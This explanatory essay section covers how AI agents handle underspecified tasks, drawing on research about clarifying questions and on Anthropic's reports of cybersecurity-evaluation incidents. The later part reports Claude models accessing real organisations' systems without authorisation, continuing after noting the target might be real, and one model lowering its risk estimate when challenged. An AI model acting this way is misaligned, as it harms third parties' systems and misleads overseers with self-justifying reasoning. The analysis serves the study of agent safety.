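The user's time and effort also depend on the kind of question. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, describe the aim as choosing a way of asking that minimises

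E [ α C(s) + β A(f, f̂(s)) ]

Here s is everything the person tells the model, C(s) is the effort this takes, f is the person's actual preferences, and f̂(s) is the model's estimate of them. A measures how much f and f̂(s) disagree, and the weights α and β set the relative importance of effort and accuracy.

Li and colleagues give the example of a user who likes articles about tennis. The user might want to follow professional tournaments or improve their own serve, and a general description of their interests could easily leave this open. In the researchers' experiments with 388 people, GPT-4 asked about the articles people wanted to read, the rules they would set for valid email addresses, and when they thought it was acceptable to steal bread. The answers were often more informative than descriptions that people wrote unprompted. People also reported that answering took less effort and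 raised considerations they hadn't thought of. So an agent can't always recover a complete goal from the user, because the user may not have formed one until the agent asks.

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, propose a stricter standard than expected cost. In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" some payment requests, and the agent pays the overdue ones. Paying is a plausible reading, but so is rejecting the requests or notifying the user. They count the payment as misaligned because nothing in the context singles out that reading. A standing instruction to pay overdue bills would have made the request clear.

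The two standards differ on whether an agent may rely on its prior. Under the expected-cost rule, an agent that is 95% sure should act when a mistake would be trivial. The stricter rule requires support from the request or the agent's records, however confident the agent is. This leads to more questions, but it protects the user when the agent's confidence is misplaced, which the agent may have no way to detect. The stricter rule therefore seems better suited to payments and deletions than to minor choices such as fonts.

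### Asking too much and too little

Agents in the AM-Bench experiments could ask questions, but nobody answered them. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average result under full instructions. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Agents rarely asked about constraints.

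The estimate is generous because it assumes that the user supplies everything missing, and it doesn't count any rules the agent broke before asking. When the context was unclear, agents also used about 66,600 more tokens per run than with full instructions, probably in part because they searched for and compared possible sources. Searching avoids interrupting the user, but in these tests it didn't restore success to its original level.

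In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let agents question a simulated user, a language model that answered only questions about information missing from the task. They made 285 incomplete tasks by removing one or two pieces of information from long tasks in three existing benchmarks, then ran agents on each to see whether the missing information mattered. Without it, every run failed on some tasks, results varied on others, and agents reliably filled the gap themselves on the rest.

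The table shows results for four of the five models on 100 tasks that require a variety of online tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Runs in which it asked | Solved without asking | Solved with asking | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
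| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. Pu and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it found unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained any question. Gemini 3 Flash more often failed to ask for something it needed, a problem the judge found in 31% of its runs with questions.

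On software repair tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and did not improve, but it had already solved 79% of the tasks without help. An agent that rarely asks may be overlooking gaps in its instructions or filling them well, and only its results can show which. On simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs and gained only 6.5 points, so frequent questions don't guarantee much improvement either.

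Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's time. When the prompt described a very busy executive, the model asked 124 questions over 300 runs, and its average progress through the tasks rose by 16.7 points. When the prompt described a supervisor waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The extra 142 questions added 8.9 points, or about 0.06 each, less than half the average gain per question with the busy executive. The model evidently still asked the executive many of its more useful questions. It also asked more often when the missing information was essential.

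These experiments didn't assign a value to the user's time, so they can't show which of the two behaviours was better. If a minute of the executive's attention is worth more than 0.06 points of progress, the shorter list of questions may be better. Pu and colleagues leave a full calculation of this trade-off to future work.

The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on missing constraints. In Pu and colleagues' tasks with online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36.7% of those with a missing constraint and 77.5% once it could ask, whereas Huang and colleagues' estimates show almost no recovery. This is probably because the two groups mean different things by a constraint. For Pu and colleagues, it is often a detail that the agent needs in order to finish, such as whether "top customers" means those who spend the most or those who order most often. For Huang and colleagues, it is a limit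 on what the agent may do. The agent can finish without knowing that limit, so it is less likely to ask about it.

This may also explain why vague wording can be worse than none. Pu and colleagues found that a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to assume confidently that they knew which file was meant, while deleting the reference could alert them that information was missing. In Huang's estimates, too, agents with a missing goal do better than agents with an ambiguous one when somebody answers their questions (36.6% against 31.6%), though they do worse when nobody answers.

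### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

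In that account, published in July, Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to a false belief about the environment and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In September, it withdrew much of this explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic said it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they had written. It now found biased reasoning, in which models read evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete the task.

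The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the system to be real in about 1% of its steps.

The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When they added stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time.

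The model's own recent actions seemed to make it more likely to continue. A reminder to stay within the assigned systems stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when three steps separated the two.

Part of this fits mistaken task inference. Completing a simulated exercise and acting on a live network are different tasks, since an action that is harmless in a simulation can hurt people on a real network. The prompt gave the model a strong reason to expect a simulation. A perfect replica of the internet would also produce the same observations as the real one, so an agent that takes this possibility seriously can't use most evidence to tell them apart. The separate copies had seen neither the prompt nor the earlier steps, so their judgements alone don't prove that the original model reasoned badly.

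Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation because many of their training environments are simulations. This explanation of the models' prior is a hypothesis. Anthropic found no single root cause, and the rate of biased reasoning didn't rise during the reinforcement learning it examined.

Mistaken inference can't explain why Mythos 5 carried on after writing that its target might be real. The fault was at least partly in how the model acted on its uncertainty. In one follow-up test, it put the probability of a real target at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, or less, without any new evidence. It should have stopped even at the lower figure. If completing the exercise has a value of 1 and damaging a real system has a value of -1,000, an agent should stop whenever the probability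 of a real system is above 0.1%.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to its behaviour. It interacted with the company's system in about 69% of replays, but in only 23% when there was a notice that access was not permitted, and in none when the operator explicitly prohibited it. The mistake therefore looks like a wrong inference about a constraint missing from the instructions. Still, the model could have checked its assumption, but it questioned its permission in only 1.5% of replays.

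Some of the models also lacked a good way to stop. An internal research model looked for other targets after its assigned one shut down. When Anthropic replayed that moment and told the model it could end an impossible task without penalty, the model ended the task within four steps every time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task during the incident itself, but an error in the harness kept the command from working.

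Anthropic later built simulated tests based on the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly concluding that the environment was fake, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. All of these results come from Anthropic, which built the models. It has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation.

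Training may offer a partial remedy. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had trained one version partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The released version left out this training, and its rewards also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees had found this version much more usable, but the company now considers removing the training a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more training of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic doesn't report the separate effect of penalising questions, so it's unclear whether the penalty also discouraged the model from checking what its task was.
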